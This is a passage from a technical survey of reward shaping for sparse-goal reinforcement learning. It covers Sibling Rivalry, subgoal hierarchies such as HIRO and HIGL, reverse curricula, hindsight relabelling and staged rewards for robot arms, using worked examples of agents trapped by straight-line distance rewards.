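| Switches on one random cell (average) | −10.88 | −9.88 |

With the plain reward, switching on a random cell loses 0.88 on average, so the agent stops doing it. With a blank sibling, the same action gains 0.12. This small gain keeps the agent trying long enough to learn which cells to switch.

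PPO with Sibling Rivalry learned the task, and it performed best with an infinite threshold, meaning that the agent learned from both siblings every time. The selection rule is therefore not essential in every task, and here the anti-goal was sufficient without it.

Hindsight relabelling also solved the task, learning it quickly from the sparse reward. A deep Q-network learned it gradually from the distance, but only when it received the reward at every step. Both methods are off-policy and make the agent take some random actions, so it never completely stops switching cells. The curiosity bonus failed, which Trott and colleagues explain by saying that reaching many different pictures does not teach the agent how the pictures relate to the target.

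They then built a three-dimensional version in Minecraft. The agent stands in a building area of 11 × 11 × 3 cells and has 100 steps to copy a square structure made of one type of block. The 4,806 possible structures have up to 34 blocks each. The agent receives a first-person view and complete grids of the area and the target. The distance is the number of cells that differ between the two grids, and the reward here is the change in distance after each block, because this sped up training.

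With the plain reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build accurately and often matched the target exactly. Trott and colleagues ran no other method on this task because of the computing required, so the result shows that Sibling Rivalry can work with images and large-scale training, but not that it works better than the other alternatives.

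### Setting the inclusion threshold

The threshold ε is the only new setting, but in a hard maze it determines whether the method works. Trott and colleagues repeated the point maze experiment with ε set to each whole number from 0 to 10, a range that covers the width of the maze, and found three kinds of behaviour.

At low values, the agent explored too much. It discarded most of the closer rollouts and approached the goal slowly, and sibling rollouts tended to end increasingly far apart. At high values, it explored too little and settled in the corridor at the top of the maze, as it did with the plain reward. It reached the goal at values between these ranges. The main experiment used a value of 5 for the point maze and 10 for the ant maze.

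A designer can tell from these symptoms which way to adjust the threshold ε, and needs to log only the distance to the goal and the distance between siblings. If the siblings drift apart while the distance to the goal barely falls, ε is probably too low. If the distance to the goal drops quickly and then levels off without any success, ε is probably too high. Trott and colleagues expect that a much coarser search than theirs would find a good value.

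Choosing ε is harder in deeper traps. Sibling Rivalry was tested in U-shaped mazes with total lengths from 7 to 31 units. In the longest, the dead end was about 1.5 units from the goal on average, and the agent had to move roughly ten times that distance away before it could approach. The method solved this maze reasonably well, but only with ε between about 0.2 and 0.8. The whole-number sweep that worked in the point maze would have missed this range. A designer should therefore try values below 1 when the map shows that the agent must move far from the goal to escape the trap.

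One of the paper's three reviewers pointed out that the method cannot adjust ε automatically. This matters most when a single policy has to learn several layouts. An ε of 5 worked in the point maze, but the highest value that worked in the long U was 0.8, so a fixed value may suit one layout and fail in the other.

### Objections about corridors and resets

In a straight corridor, one sibling rollout usually ends ahead of the other. A reviewer of Trott and colleagues' paper objected that an agent learning from the rear rollout would retreat from its sibling, back towards the start. The reviewer argued that if the method relied on the ordinary distance reward to overcome this backward push, it should fail in two long corridors joined in a U.

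Trott and colleagues replied by testing both layouts. Sibling Rivalry solved straight corridors 5 to 25 units long without difficulty, and it solved the longest with every threshold they tried. It also solved the U-shaped mazes, within the limits on ε just described. Hindsight relabelling and the curiosity bonus failed on the longest version of each layout.

The reward formula explains why the feared push away from the goal does not appear in a straight corridor. Each unit the rear rollout retreats adds 1 to its distance from its sibling and 1 to its distance from the goal, and these cancel, so the reward favors neither retreating nor advancing. In the upper passage, with a sibling at (4, 2), an episode earns −4 whether it ends at (7, 2) or at (9, 2). Training moves the agent forward through front rollouts, which are used if they end near their siblings or reach the goal. This is probably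 why very low thresholds slow progress.

The reviewer raised the paper's score from 5 to 6 after seeing these results, but still did not fully understand why the method works in the U.

Two reviewers objected that sibling rollouts require control over where an episode starts. This is usually easy in a simulator, but someone or something has to return a physical robot to its starting point. One reviewer gave the example of DMLab, a set of simulated environments that creates a new map for every episode, so successive episodes do not share a map.

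In response, Trott and colleagues tested siblings with separately drawn starts. Compared with identical starts, the agents learned faster in the point maze and about equally fast in the picture-copying task. Neither task therefore requires exact resets. But the point maze starts all lay in the same corner, so both siblings faced much the same obstacles. If one sibling started in the lower passage of the folded corridor and the other in the upper passage, the second one's final position would reveal little about the first one's trap. Trott and colleagues similarly warn about tasks in which different starts lead to different local optima.

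### Why it should work, and whether it preserves the best policy

Trott and colleagues give a partial explanation, which builds on their account of how training settles in a trap. It uses the same φ, the probability that a rollout ends closer to the goal than a sibling does. Suppose the policy π produces a rollout τ with probability π(τ). Among closer siblings, τ then appears in proportion to

ρᶜ(τ) = π(τ) φ(τ),

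and among farther siblings in proportion to

ρᶠ(τ) = π(τ) (1 − φ(τ)).

The difference between them is π(τ)(2φ(τ) − 1), which is positive when φ(τ) is above one half. Training tends to reinforce these rollouts, so the closer siblings are samples of the behaviour the policy is moving towards.

The quantity 2φ − 1 ranks rollouts in the same order as the distance reward, but with different gaps between them. The argument describes the general direction of training on distance and does not prove that moving away from a sibling, or discarding the closer rollout, will free the agent. Trott and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and leave a formal analysis for later work, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

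The Sibling Rivalry paper also states that the method preserves the optimal policies of the sparse-reward task. This is true in the important case where some policy can reach the goal every time, because that policy earns 1 in every episode and no other policy can do better. The reward also approaches the sparse reward as the agent improves. When one sibling succeeds, its final state is within δ of the goal, so the two distances in the other sibling's reward almost cancel. If that other sibling fails, it scores between −δ and 0.

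When no policy can succeed every time, the claim can fail. Take the earlier choice between staying in the corridor's dead end and trying the route, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends at the far corner. A failed attempt earns about 0 if its sibling succeeded and −10.2 if its sibling failed at the same corner. The average reward for trying is

p − 10.2(1 − p)²,

compared with −2 for always staying in the dead end. Trying has the higher average only if p is above about 50%. The plain distance reward required 73%, so Sibling Rivalry reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the sparse reward, trying would be better at any p above zero. A second reviewer made the general point that the new reward comes with no guarantee of the best policy for the original task.

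Training may still move the agent out of the dead end when p is low, because it compares single rollouts rather than whole policies. As long as most siblings end in the dead end, even a failed trip to the corner earns −0.20 instead of −2. But the selection rule makes the final outcome hard to predict, because an agent that discards episodes according to how they ended no longer follows the gradient of its average reward. Even a proof about the best policy under this reward would not show where training stops.

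A designer who needs a guarantee can use exact potential-based shaping, but it does not push the agent out of a trap. If success is unreliable even for a good policy, switching to the sparse reward makes sense once the agent reaches the goal regularly.

### Replications and later use

Few researchers have tested the method independently. The closest to a replication is *SIBRE* (Nath, Ray and colleagues, 2020), which ran the released code, with its settings unchanged, on the point maze. SIBRE's own method replaces an episode's final reward with the difference between the episode's return and a running average of past returns, so the final reward is positive only when the agent beats that average. The paper compared Sibling Rivalry with and without this change, using three runs of each.

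Nath and colleagues report that the addition made agents reach the best policy sooner, whereas PPO alone fails on this maze. The experiment confirms that other people can run the code and improve on its results, but it used the original program and maze, so it does not show how well the method transfers to new tasks. Nath and colleagues also note that Sibling Rivalry works only with on-policy algorithms, so it cannot learn from stored episodes.

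The most substantial later use of Sibling Rivalry is in *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020), co-written by three of the method's four inventors. They trained agents to learn ten skills, each of which leads to a different part of a maze. The reward for a skill falls as the straight-line distance to its target area grows, regardless of walls, so it creates the usual traps. In a 10 × 10 maze with narrow openings between its areas, policies tended to get stuck, and Campos and colleagues describe Sibling Rivalry as crucial for avoiding this.

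In a simpler 5 × 5 maze, they also trained the skills without Sibling Rivalry, but using it greatly reduced the number of runs that got stuck while they were searching for good settings. They tried thresholds of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. They did not publish success rates with and without the method, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

This project also adapted the mazes from the released code, which have stayed in use longer than the method. *AMPED* (2025) uses the tree-shaped maze to compare skill-learning methods. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Sibling Rivalry among earlier work on shaped rewards. A patent document with filings from May 2019, *Solving sparse reward tasks using self-balancing shaped rewards*, describes the same reward and inclusion rule, so its legal status is worth checking when planning a commercial product.

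Several recent methods compare sibling rollouts for other purposes. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) trains language agents by saving a task's state partway through and restoring it to run several continuations. It scores each continuation relative to the returns of the others, and does not reward them for ending in different places. The resets that worried the reviewers are easy here because the agents work in software that can restore a saved state.

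*Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) is closer in purpose. It trains a video model that tends to produce only one outcome when several are possible, comparing each generated video with others made independently. A measure of the spread of outcomes, for which 1 is ideal, rose from 0.54 with a single comparison to 0.86 with the full method. The aim is to match how often each outcome really occurs, whereas Sibling Rivalry spreads the outcomes only until the agent finds the goal.

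An agent can also be pushed away from failed attempts without paired rollouts. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) analyses SGCRL, in which the agent acts as if it were rewarded for reaching states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. Until the agent first reaches the goal, each failed episode makes the representations of the states along its path less similar to the goal's, so the agent tries other states. After the first success, training raises the implied reward along the successful path. SGCRL needs no sibling rollout or inclusion threshold, and it lowers the implied reward of every state on a failed path, while Sibling Rivalry uses only the final state.

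## Using sparse goals, curricula and subgoals instead

Sibling Rivalry keeps the long-range distance reward and counteracts the dead ends it creates. A designer can also stop basing the reward on distance to a faraway goal and instead give the agent nearby targets or easier versions of the task. These methods differ mainly in where the agent's knowledge of the route comes from.

### Why nearby targets are safer

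If the nearest obstacle is r metres away, a robot can drive in a straight line to any point within r metres, so the straight-line distance to that point equals the shortest-path distance. An obstacle is more likely to block the way to a target that is farther away. The designer can therefore set intermediate targets, called *subgoals*, and reward the agent for approaching the current subgoal instead of the final goal.

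In the folded corridor, three subgoals remove the trap: the far corner at (10, 0), the start of the upper passage at (10, 2) and the goal at (0, 2). The legs are 6, 2 and 10 units long, and each is a straight line through open space. Each of the 18 steps now brings the agent closer to its current subgoal.

Suppose instead that the first subgoal is (4, 2), directly across the wall from the start. It is closer to the goal than the start is, and it is 2 units from the start in a straight line, but the route to it is 14 units long. The start is the closest point to it in the lower passage. A step in either direction increases the distance from 2 to 2.24, so the agent learns to stay at the start instead of getting stuck in the dead end.

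### Learning where to put the subgoals

A designer with a map can check each leg for walls. Without a map, the agent has to learn where to put the subgoals. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy chooses the actions. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called HIRO. Every c steps, its high-level policy outputs a desired change g in the agent's position and posture. For a move from s to s′, the low-level policy receives

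−‖s + g − s′‖,

which is minus the distance that remains. The command then becomes s + g − s′, so the target stays at the same place in the world. If a robot at (4, 0) has the command (3, 0) and moves one unit right, its reward is −2 and its new command is (2, 0).

HIRO's high-level policy learns from the task's own reward. In Nachum and colleagues' mazes, that reward was the negative straight-line distance to the final target at every step, so the high-level policy still has a long-range distance reward. The hierarchy makes this reward less harmful in two ways.

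Exploration becomes more persistent. A random walker that keeps each direction for c moves gets about √(cn) steps from its start in n moves, instead of √n. With c = 10, it needs a tenth as many moves to get equally far from its start.

The high-level policy also discounts later rewards less. In the U-shaped maze, the target is 16 units from the start in a straight line and about 48 along the route, and an agent can get within 12 units by walking up to the wall. Suppose the trip takes 300 of the 500 steps in an episode. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the return is about −1,640 for the trip and −1,240 for waiting at the wall, so waiting is optimal. Nachum and colleagues used 0.99 at both levels, but the high-level discount applies once per decision. If a decision lasts ten steps, the return is about −3,960 for the trip and −4,770 for waiting, so the trip becomes optimal, although the reward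 is still hard to learn from.

Varied training targets helped too. They came from a square covering the whole maze, so the agent could practise reaching places partway round the bend, and HIRO reached the far end in 99% of tests. But two other tasks had a fixed target. In Ant Push, a simulated ant that walks straight towards the target pushes a block into its own path, so it has to go round the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across. HIRO succeeded in 92% of tests on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall, while a single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on either task.

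Hierarchical methods can still get stuck when given a distance reward. Nachum and colleagues also tested SNN4HRL, which first learns skills for moving in various directions and then learns to switch between them. Adding a distance reward did not help much, because SNN4HRL often quickly converged to a local optimum.

HIRO learns from stored episodes, but its low-level policy keeps changing, so a command that once moved the ant left may now have a different effect. To correct for this, HIRO compares ten possible commands and replaces the stored one with whichever would make the current low-level policy most likely to repeat the recorded actions. Skipping this correction did little harm in the easier tasks but clearly hurt performance in Ant Push and Ant Fall.

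### Choosing subgoals from places already visited

HIRO's high-level policy can output any position within its range as a subgoal, including one behind a wall. Kim, Seo and Shin (2021) introduce HIGL in *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. It narrows the choice of subgoals using *landmarks*, which are states the agent has already visited.

1. Choose 20 visited states that are far apart and 20 that are novel, judged by a network's prediction errors. The most complex maze uses 40 of each.
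2. Link these landmarks, the current state and the goal into a graph. The low-level policy's value estimates give the length of each link. Remove the long links, because the estimates are reliable only over short distances.
3. Find the shortest path to the goal and take its first landmark.
4. Mark a point a short, fixed distance from the agent in the direction of that landmark, and train the high-level policy to choose subgoals near the point.

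The agent learns the route from the places it has visited and from its estimates of which places are close together. In an ant maze with a sparse reward, HIGL succeeded in 65.1% of episodes, compared with 17.6% for an earlier method that kept subgoals within reach but did not account for novelty.

The method still uses straight-line distance in two places. Kim and colleagues use it to spread out the landmarks, so two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall count as near-duplicates. The point in step 4 lies on a straight line to the landmark, and a wall may block that line if the landmark is round a corner. A false link across a wall would also mislead the agent, as it does in a distance field.

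### Moving the start or the goal outwards

A *curriculum* is a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. According to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), one of the earliest in reinforcement learning was Asada and colleagues' "learning from easy missions", in which early episodes begin near the goal and later ones farther away.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) automated this idea in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their program places the agent at the goal, takes 50 random actions and uses the states along the way as new starts. After some training, it keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and takes further random walks from those. It also mixes in some old starts so the agent does not forget how to reach the goal from them.

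In the corridor, the starts would spread back along the upper passage, round the far end and into the lower passage. The agent learns the last step of the route first and never needs a distance reward. The starts have to come from random actions because a random walk can't pass through the wall, so the knowledge of the route comes from the simulator. Adding random noise to the goal's coordinates instead could place a start in the dead end, 2 units from the goal in a straight line but 22 by the route.

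Florensa and colleagues also added a distance penalty to the sparse reward. The penalty made little difference when a robot arm had to put a ring on a peg, but it hurt performance considerably when the arm had to turn a key in a lock. They explain that the agent does not need the penalty near the goal, and that the penalty leads it to a local optimum when it is far from the goal.

The method requires a simulator that can start an episode in any state, one known goal state and actions that the agent can roughly reverse. It also expands in every direction, which wastes effort when the real start is far away. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore expands from both ends. Half of the training episodes aim for the final goal from starts that gradually move away from it. The other half begin at the real start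 and aim for goals that gradually move outwards.

Their program, BVER, chooses where to expand next by drawing a random point in the task space and taking a random walk from the nearest stored state. This favours states at the edge of the explored region. In half of the draws, the point comes from the states already mastered on the other side, so the two regions grow toward each other. The table shows how many training iterations several versions needed to reach 75% success in three point mazes.

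| Version | U-shaped maze | N-shaped maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends, half of the draws aimed at the other side | 160 | 800 | 140 |
| Both ends, no draws aimed at the other side | 340 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Both ends, every draw aimed at the other side | 260 | 1,500 | 240 |
| Only the goals move | 380 | 1,100 | 440 |
| Only the starts move | 440 | Not reached | 400 |

Always heading for the other side nearly doubled the training time in the N-shaped maze. The program finds the nearest state by straight-line distance, and Pfammatter and colleagues suggest that walls blocked the direct path. A curriculum that uses straight-line distance to decide where to expand can therefore run into the same dead ends as a distance reward.

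Irreversible moves also caused problems. When a four-legged robot had to climb a 0.7 m box, expanding only from the ground never reached 75% success. Expanding from the top worked much better, because random actions easily take the robot off a box but rarely onto it.

A curriculum can avoid resets to unusual states by keeping the start fixed and moving only the goal. The program picks goals from places the agent can reach, so the route comes from the agent's own exploration. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) points out that drawing goals uniformly at random is inefficient, because most are too hard early in training and too easy later. Choosing the reached state with the shortest straight-line distance to the final goal would be worse in the corridor, because it would send the agent into the dead end.

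A recorded demonstration can also supply the route. Training episodes start from states along the recording, at first near its end. On the 0.7 m box, this took about 1,600 iterations, while BVER needed about 4,000 to reach roughly 90% success. But the policies trained from a demonstration did worse with unfamiliar starts and goals, probably because their training included few states away from the recorded path.

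### When relabelling is not enough

Hindsight relabelling produces a curriculum without control over where episodes start. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this curriculum as implicit because the relabelled goals are at first ones that even a random agent can reach, and they become harder as the agent improves. This works well if the goals the agent reaches gradually extend to the ones that matter.

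Relabelling may not help in the corridor. Early episodes end at places such as (2, 0) and (6, 0), so the agent learns to go left for goals with a small x coordinate and right for goals with a large one. The real goal, at (0, 2), has the smallest x coordinate, and a neural network is likely to treat it like nearby goals in the lower passage and send the agent left. No episode has reached the upper passage, so the agent has no data showing that a goal with y = 2 requires the opposite direction. Relabelling the resulting episodes makes the agent better at reaching the dead end, so it falls into the same trap even though it never received a distance reward.

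Relabelling would work better with a wide range of task goals, because some of them would lead the agent around the bend in the maze. It is weakest with a single distant goal, as in Trott and colleagues' point maze. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) fixed the goal at the most distant point of two ant mazes, and SAC with relabelling never succeeded.

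Choosing which goals the agent pursues can help. In *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019), a method that chose intermediate goals from past experience clearly outperformed relabelling alone. It also outperformed relabelling combined with an idealised generator of medium-difficulty goals, so choosing goals of the right difficulty doesn't fully explain the benefit.

More relabelling does not always help. When Nachum and colleagues relabelled the low-level policy's experience with random goals, HIRO learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. They suspect this happened because the low-level policy had to learn to reach almost any target, instead of only those the high-level policy set.

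There is little theoretical assurance that a policy will reach distant goals. Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, bound how much worse a policy can do on new goals than on those it trained on. They tighten the bound by describing each goal with a combination of learned codes, so a new goal can be a new combination of familiar parts. But the bound covers average performance over a distribution of goals that training has sampled, so it doesn't guarantee performance on a single goal in a passage the agent has never entered.

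### Exploring with one hard goal

Surprisingly, given these failures, an agent can learn by attempting the same distant goal in every episode. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) showed this in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, using contrastive learning without rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. The agent aimed only for that goal when collecting data, but the method trained the policy on states the agent had reached, as relabelling does.

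The tasks were a spiral maze and three robot-arm tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg. A random policy never succeeded in 400,000 episodes of the maze or 600,000 of each arm task. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 11,724 episodes in the maze, 3,197 in the lid task, 9,329 in the block task and 15,895 in the peg task. It also did considerably better than a version that practised on human-chosen goals of varying difficulty.

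SAC rarely reached the goal on any task, whether its reward was sparse, sparse with relabelling, or dense. In the maze, the dense reward was based on distance to the goal. The agent trained with this reward did earn more of it as training went on, which is consistent with the agent being trapped, but Grace Liu and colleagues did not report where its episodes ended.

Exploration failed when the critic was a single network that scored the state, action and goal together, instead of comparing two separate representations. The policy also did worse when it was trained only on the hard goal, so the agent had not simply specialised in one task.

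The agent explores by elimination, because failed episodes make the visited states look less like the goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* compares this to R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes every unfamiliar state has the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise. In the corridor, the agent should therefore become less likely to return to the dead end after enough visits.

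The same study found that the agent also explored well without a neural network, using a table that stored a list of numbers for each state. When the table stored only a similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The compact lists seem to matter because states have to share a limited number of dimensions.

The agent is still vulnerable to places that resemble the goal. When the experimenters gave a patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent kept detouring to it, even on trips that ended at the real goal. In the worst case, the agent would have to search the entire state space, although this did not happen in the experiments. The method also has no guarantee on how many samples it needs. When Grace Liu and colleagues set an unreachable goal in a maze, the agent headed for it and got stuck, leaving many places unexplored.

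Park and colleagues extend the approach with C-Slerp, a method that adds subgoals. It represents each state as a point on a sphere and places subgoals along the arc from the current state to the goal. If the two are 90° apart, two subgoals would lie at about 30° and 60°. A learned rotation adjusts these positions to allow for moves that are easier in one direction than the other. The method estimates how many subgoals the trip needs, then pursues the farthest one that the policy seems able to reach.

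In the two ant mazes with one distant goal, C-Slerp succeeded more often than ordinary contrastive learning. The only other method with any success was L3P, which plans over a graph of learned landmarks. Adjusting the number of subgoals worked better than any fixed number Park and colleagues tried, both in a long U-shaped maze and on a task of stacking eight cubes. They tested C-Slerp only in simulation, and it needs a lot of practice.

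### What each option needs

Curricula that move the start depend most on resets. They need no map or distance reward if a simulator can begin an episode in any state, the designer knows one goal state, and the agent can roughly reverse its moves. Expanding from both the start and the goal is safer when the start is far away or one direction is much harder than the other. On a physical robot, moving the goal is usually easier. Pfammatter and colleagues cite two methods, VaPRL and IBC, that build curricula from stored experience and need no resets.

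Relabelling works best with a wide range of goals, because success on nearby goals can spread to distant ones. A wide range also helps HIRO, although HIRO can work with a fixed target. If there is only one distant goal, contrastive exploration is a better choice, provided that many attempts are practical. At one minute per attempt, the first successes on Grace Liu and colleagues' tasks would take two to eleven days of continuous practice.

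Data the agent has already collected are most useful if they cover both sides of the obstacle. The designer can use them to choose landmarks or, if the simulator allows it, start episodes from the recorded states. If the data include a complete trip to the goal, the fastest option is probably to start episodes near the end of the trip and gradually move the start earlier. If the data stop at the dead end, the agent still has to explore to get past it.

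## Manipulation: blocked approaches and staged rewards

A robot arm can reach a dead end even on an uncluttered table. Moving an object usually involves two distances, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target, and designers often reward the arm for reducing both. An obstacle can block either path, and it is often harder to notice than a wall on a floor plan.

A hand outside a bin gets closest to an object inside by pressing against the bin's wall. A hand reaching for a cup in a closed cupboard has to pull the door outwards first, away from the cup. The object itself can also block the approach. To push a box towards itself, a robot has to move its gripper round to the far side of the box, but the near side is closer, and pushing there moves the box further away. Joint limits can also force a detour. If a joint can turn 170° either way from its middle position, it has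 to turn 330° to get from 165° to −165°, although the two positions are only 30° apart.

### An object behind a low wall

Suppose a small object lies 0.10 m from its target, and a thin wall 0.20 m high stands midway between them. The arm has to lift the object over the wall.

| Position of the object | Straight-line distance to the target | Shortest-path distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 m | 0.41 m |
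| Pressed against the wall | 0.05 m | 0.41 m |
| At the top of the wall | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| Directly above the target, level with the top | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Target | 0 | 0 |

Sliding the object up to the wall halves its straight-line distance to the target but shortens the remaining route by only 6 mm. Lifting it from there lowers the reward all the way to the top, so the arm keeps pressing the object against the wall. The object gets closer to the target than it was at the wall only in the last 5 cm of the 41 cm route.

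The first centimetre of lifting raises the distance by only 1 mm, a small penalty. But lifting needs a firm grip for the whole climb, while pushing needs only contact, so an untrained arm will discover pushing long before lifting.

A loose success test would count this failure as a success. In their pushing task, Andrychowicz and colleagues count an object as delivered if it is within 7 cm of its target, and the object here would pass that test while still behind the wall.

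Bing, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Robotic Manipulation via Graph-Based Hindsight Goal Generation*, documented this dead end in a simulated task where an arm has to push a cube around obstacles. The arm received a sparse reward, and the program used distance only to choose practice goals from places the cube had already reached. With straight-line distance, the program kept choosing places next to the obstacle, so the arm pushed the cube against it and never succeeded in 400 training iterations. With shortest-path distance, the arm's success rate reached 80% after 170 iterations and over 90% after 300. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, which introduced the straight-line version, had already found that shortest-path distance made learning faster in a pushing task with a fixed wall.

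Straight-line distance did less harm when the arm had to lift the cube over an obstacle. Agents using it eventually learned, but more slowly and with large differences between runs. Bing and colleagues explain that the distance was still partly valid in the horizontal directions.

One approach computes shortest paths on a three-dimensional grid and stores the distance between every pair of free points. The grid spacing has to be smaller than the thinnest side of any obstacle. For a wall 1 cm thick in a workspace 30 cm on each side, that means about 30,000 points and nearly 900 million stored distances. The grid also describes only where the object can go, so it can show a short, clear route even when the gripper cannot reach the object or the arm cannot carry it along that route.

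### Three tasks where distance rewards failed without a wall

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested distance rewards on a simulated seven-joint Fetch arm. It had to push a box to a point on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. None of these tasks has an obstacle. They trained DDPG with rewards of the form

r = λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p,

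where g is the target, s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and p is a power. With λ = 0 this is minus the distance, and with λ = 1 it is the reduction in distance. The version with λ = 0 and p = 2 did best, but no version solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object did not help either.

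With a sparse reward and relabelling, the same algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly. With a sparse reward alone, it solved none.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" gives two possible explanations for why distance rewards failed on its robot-arm tasks. The first is that the distance reward differs greatly from the success test, which checks only whether the object is close enough to the target at the end. The second is that the reward discourages exploration by penalizing clumsy behaviour, such as pushing the box the wrong way. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

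That can happen because random pushes increase the average squared distance to the target. If the box is a distance d from the target and a push moves it by ε in a random direction, the average squared distance afterwards is d² + ε². A random push of 5 cm from 15 cm away raises the average from 225 to 250 cm², so an arm that cannot yet aim does better by leaving the box alone. This resembles the picture-copying task, where the agent stopped switching pixels on. With the sparse reward, a bad push is not penalised, and relabelling lets the arm learn from it.

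The result does not show that distance rewards always fail in manipulation. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, suggested also combining relabelling with shaping on a task where shaping alone is known to work. Max-reward learning later solved pushing and sliding with a reward based on straight-line distance, so the learning algorithm matters too. But Valieva and Banerjee's results, described earlier, agree with the original finding.

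Later work also found limits to relabelling. In the original pick-and-place experiment, half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) removed this help, and relabelling alone then always failed, while a method that also learned from demonstrations succeeded. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found another solution. They put the target on the table in some episodes and in the air in others, so that the arm could learn to move the box before it learned to lift it.

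Relabelling also works poorly when a task requires several precise steps in sequence, such as plugging in an audio cable with two arms. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent that relabels only its own episodes can become very good at reaching states near the start without completing the task. They instead took the relabelled goals from a few successful demonstrations, which cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about ten on most of their four tasks.

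### Rewarding one stage at a time

A staged reward gives separate credit for reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it and placing it. The arm then earns reward for closing its fingers on the object, even though this brings the object no nearer to the target. The amounts are hard to choose because the arm can learn to stop at any stage instead of finishing the task.

Yamada, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments*, use a reward of this kind to train a simulated Sawyer arm to lift an object out of a deep box. At each step the arm receives

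max[0.1(1 − tanh 10a), 0.35G, 0.35G + 0.15(1 − tanh 15h)] + 150S.

Here a is the distance in metres from the gripper to the object, and h is how far the object is below its target height. G is 1 when both fingers touch the object, and S is 1 on success. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each distance term is largest when its distance is zero. Because the formula takes the highest of the three values, the arm loses no reward from the reaching stage once it grasps the object.

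Suppose the object is 0.20 m below its target height, and the box wall has the same dimensions as in the earlier example. The formula then gives these rewards per step, before any success bonus.

| What the arm does | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Presses its hand against the outside of the box, 5 cm from the object | 0.054 |
| Raises its hand to the top of the wall | 0.003 |
| Hovers 1 cm from the object | 0.090 |
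| Touches the object with both fingers | 0.351 |
| Holds the object halfway up | 0.364 |
| Holds the object at the target height | 0.500 |

The first two rows show the familiar trap, because the reaching stage still uses straight-line distance. The arm could also get stuck hovering near the object. A hand 1 cm away already receives 90% of the maximum reaching reward, while a clumsy grasp might knock the object 5 cm away and reduce the reward to 0.054. The arm receives the grasping reward only once both fingers touch the object. They don't need to hold it, so resting two closed fingertips on top would also earn 0.35.

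After grasping the object, the arm has little immediate incentive to lift it. Raising it halfway adds only 0.013 per step, while dropping it loses at least 0.25. The success bonus therefore has to make lifting worthwhile. Holding the object at the bottom for all 250 steps of an episode earns about 88 before discounting, so a bonus of 150 makes success the better choice. If the bonus were 50 and success ended the episode, an arm that could finish with 150 steps left would earn more by continuing to hold the object, which would bring in about 52.

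Placing an object makes this problem worse because the arm has to let go. If letting go ends the reward for grasping, the arm may hold the object over the target until time runs out. To prevent this, the designer can keep giving the full stage reward after a correct release, or make the bonus for placing the object larger than the total holding reward for the remaining steps.

In two pushing tasks, Yamada and colleagues gave a distance reward only when the gripper was within 10 cm of the object or the object was within 10 cm of its target. They note that a dense reward over all states can lead to sub-optimal solutions. Limiting the reward to a radius works if no obstacle fits inside that radius. In the wall example, the object starts exactly 10 cm from the target, so the arm would still get more reward by pressing the object against the wall.

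### Following a planned motion

When the designer has a geometric model of the parts, a motion planner can compute a collision-free path, and the designer can base the reward on that path instead of the straight-line distance to the goal. Thomas, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robotic Assembly from CAD*, take the geometry from design files that manufacturers already have. Their motivating example is a ring lying on the floor beside a peg. The ring has to go over the top of the peg, but a learner that minimises the ring's distance to its final position is likely to slide it sideways until it touches the peg.

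They place reference points at equal intervals along the planned path and assign one to each time step. The cost is the sum, over all time steps, of the distance between the part and that step's reference point. In the wall example, if the object is still at the bottom when the reference point is at the top, the two are 0.20 m apart, so lifting the object reduces this cost. The last several reference points lie at the goal. If there are enough of them, any trajectory that reaches the goal has a lower cost than one that does not.

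The robot still has to learn, because following the path exactly may not work. If the ring arrives slightly off-centre, a simple tracking controller pushes it down onto the rim of the peg instead of moving it sideways. Thomas and colleagues started training from such a controller, which reduced the number of trials. The path-following cost worked significantly better than the ordinary distance cost, and a PR2 robot learned to assemble real parts. One drawback is that the reference point is tied to the clock, so the cost penalizes a robot that falls behind even if it is on the right path.

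Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, remove the clock. If the plan has L points and point k (counting from zero) is the nearest to the current state, the reward is

(1 − Δ) · (k + 1)/L · g(distance to point k),

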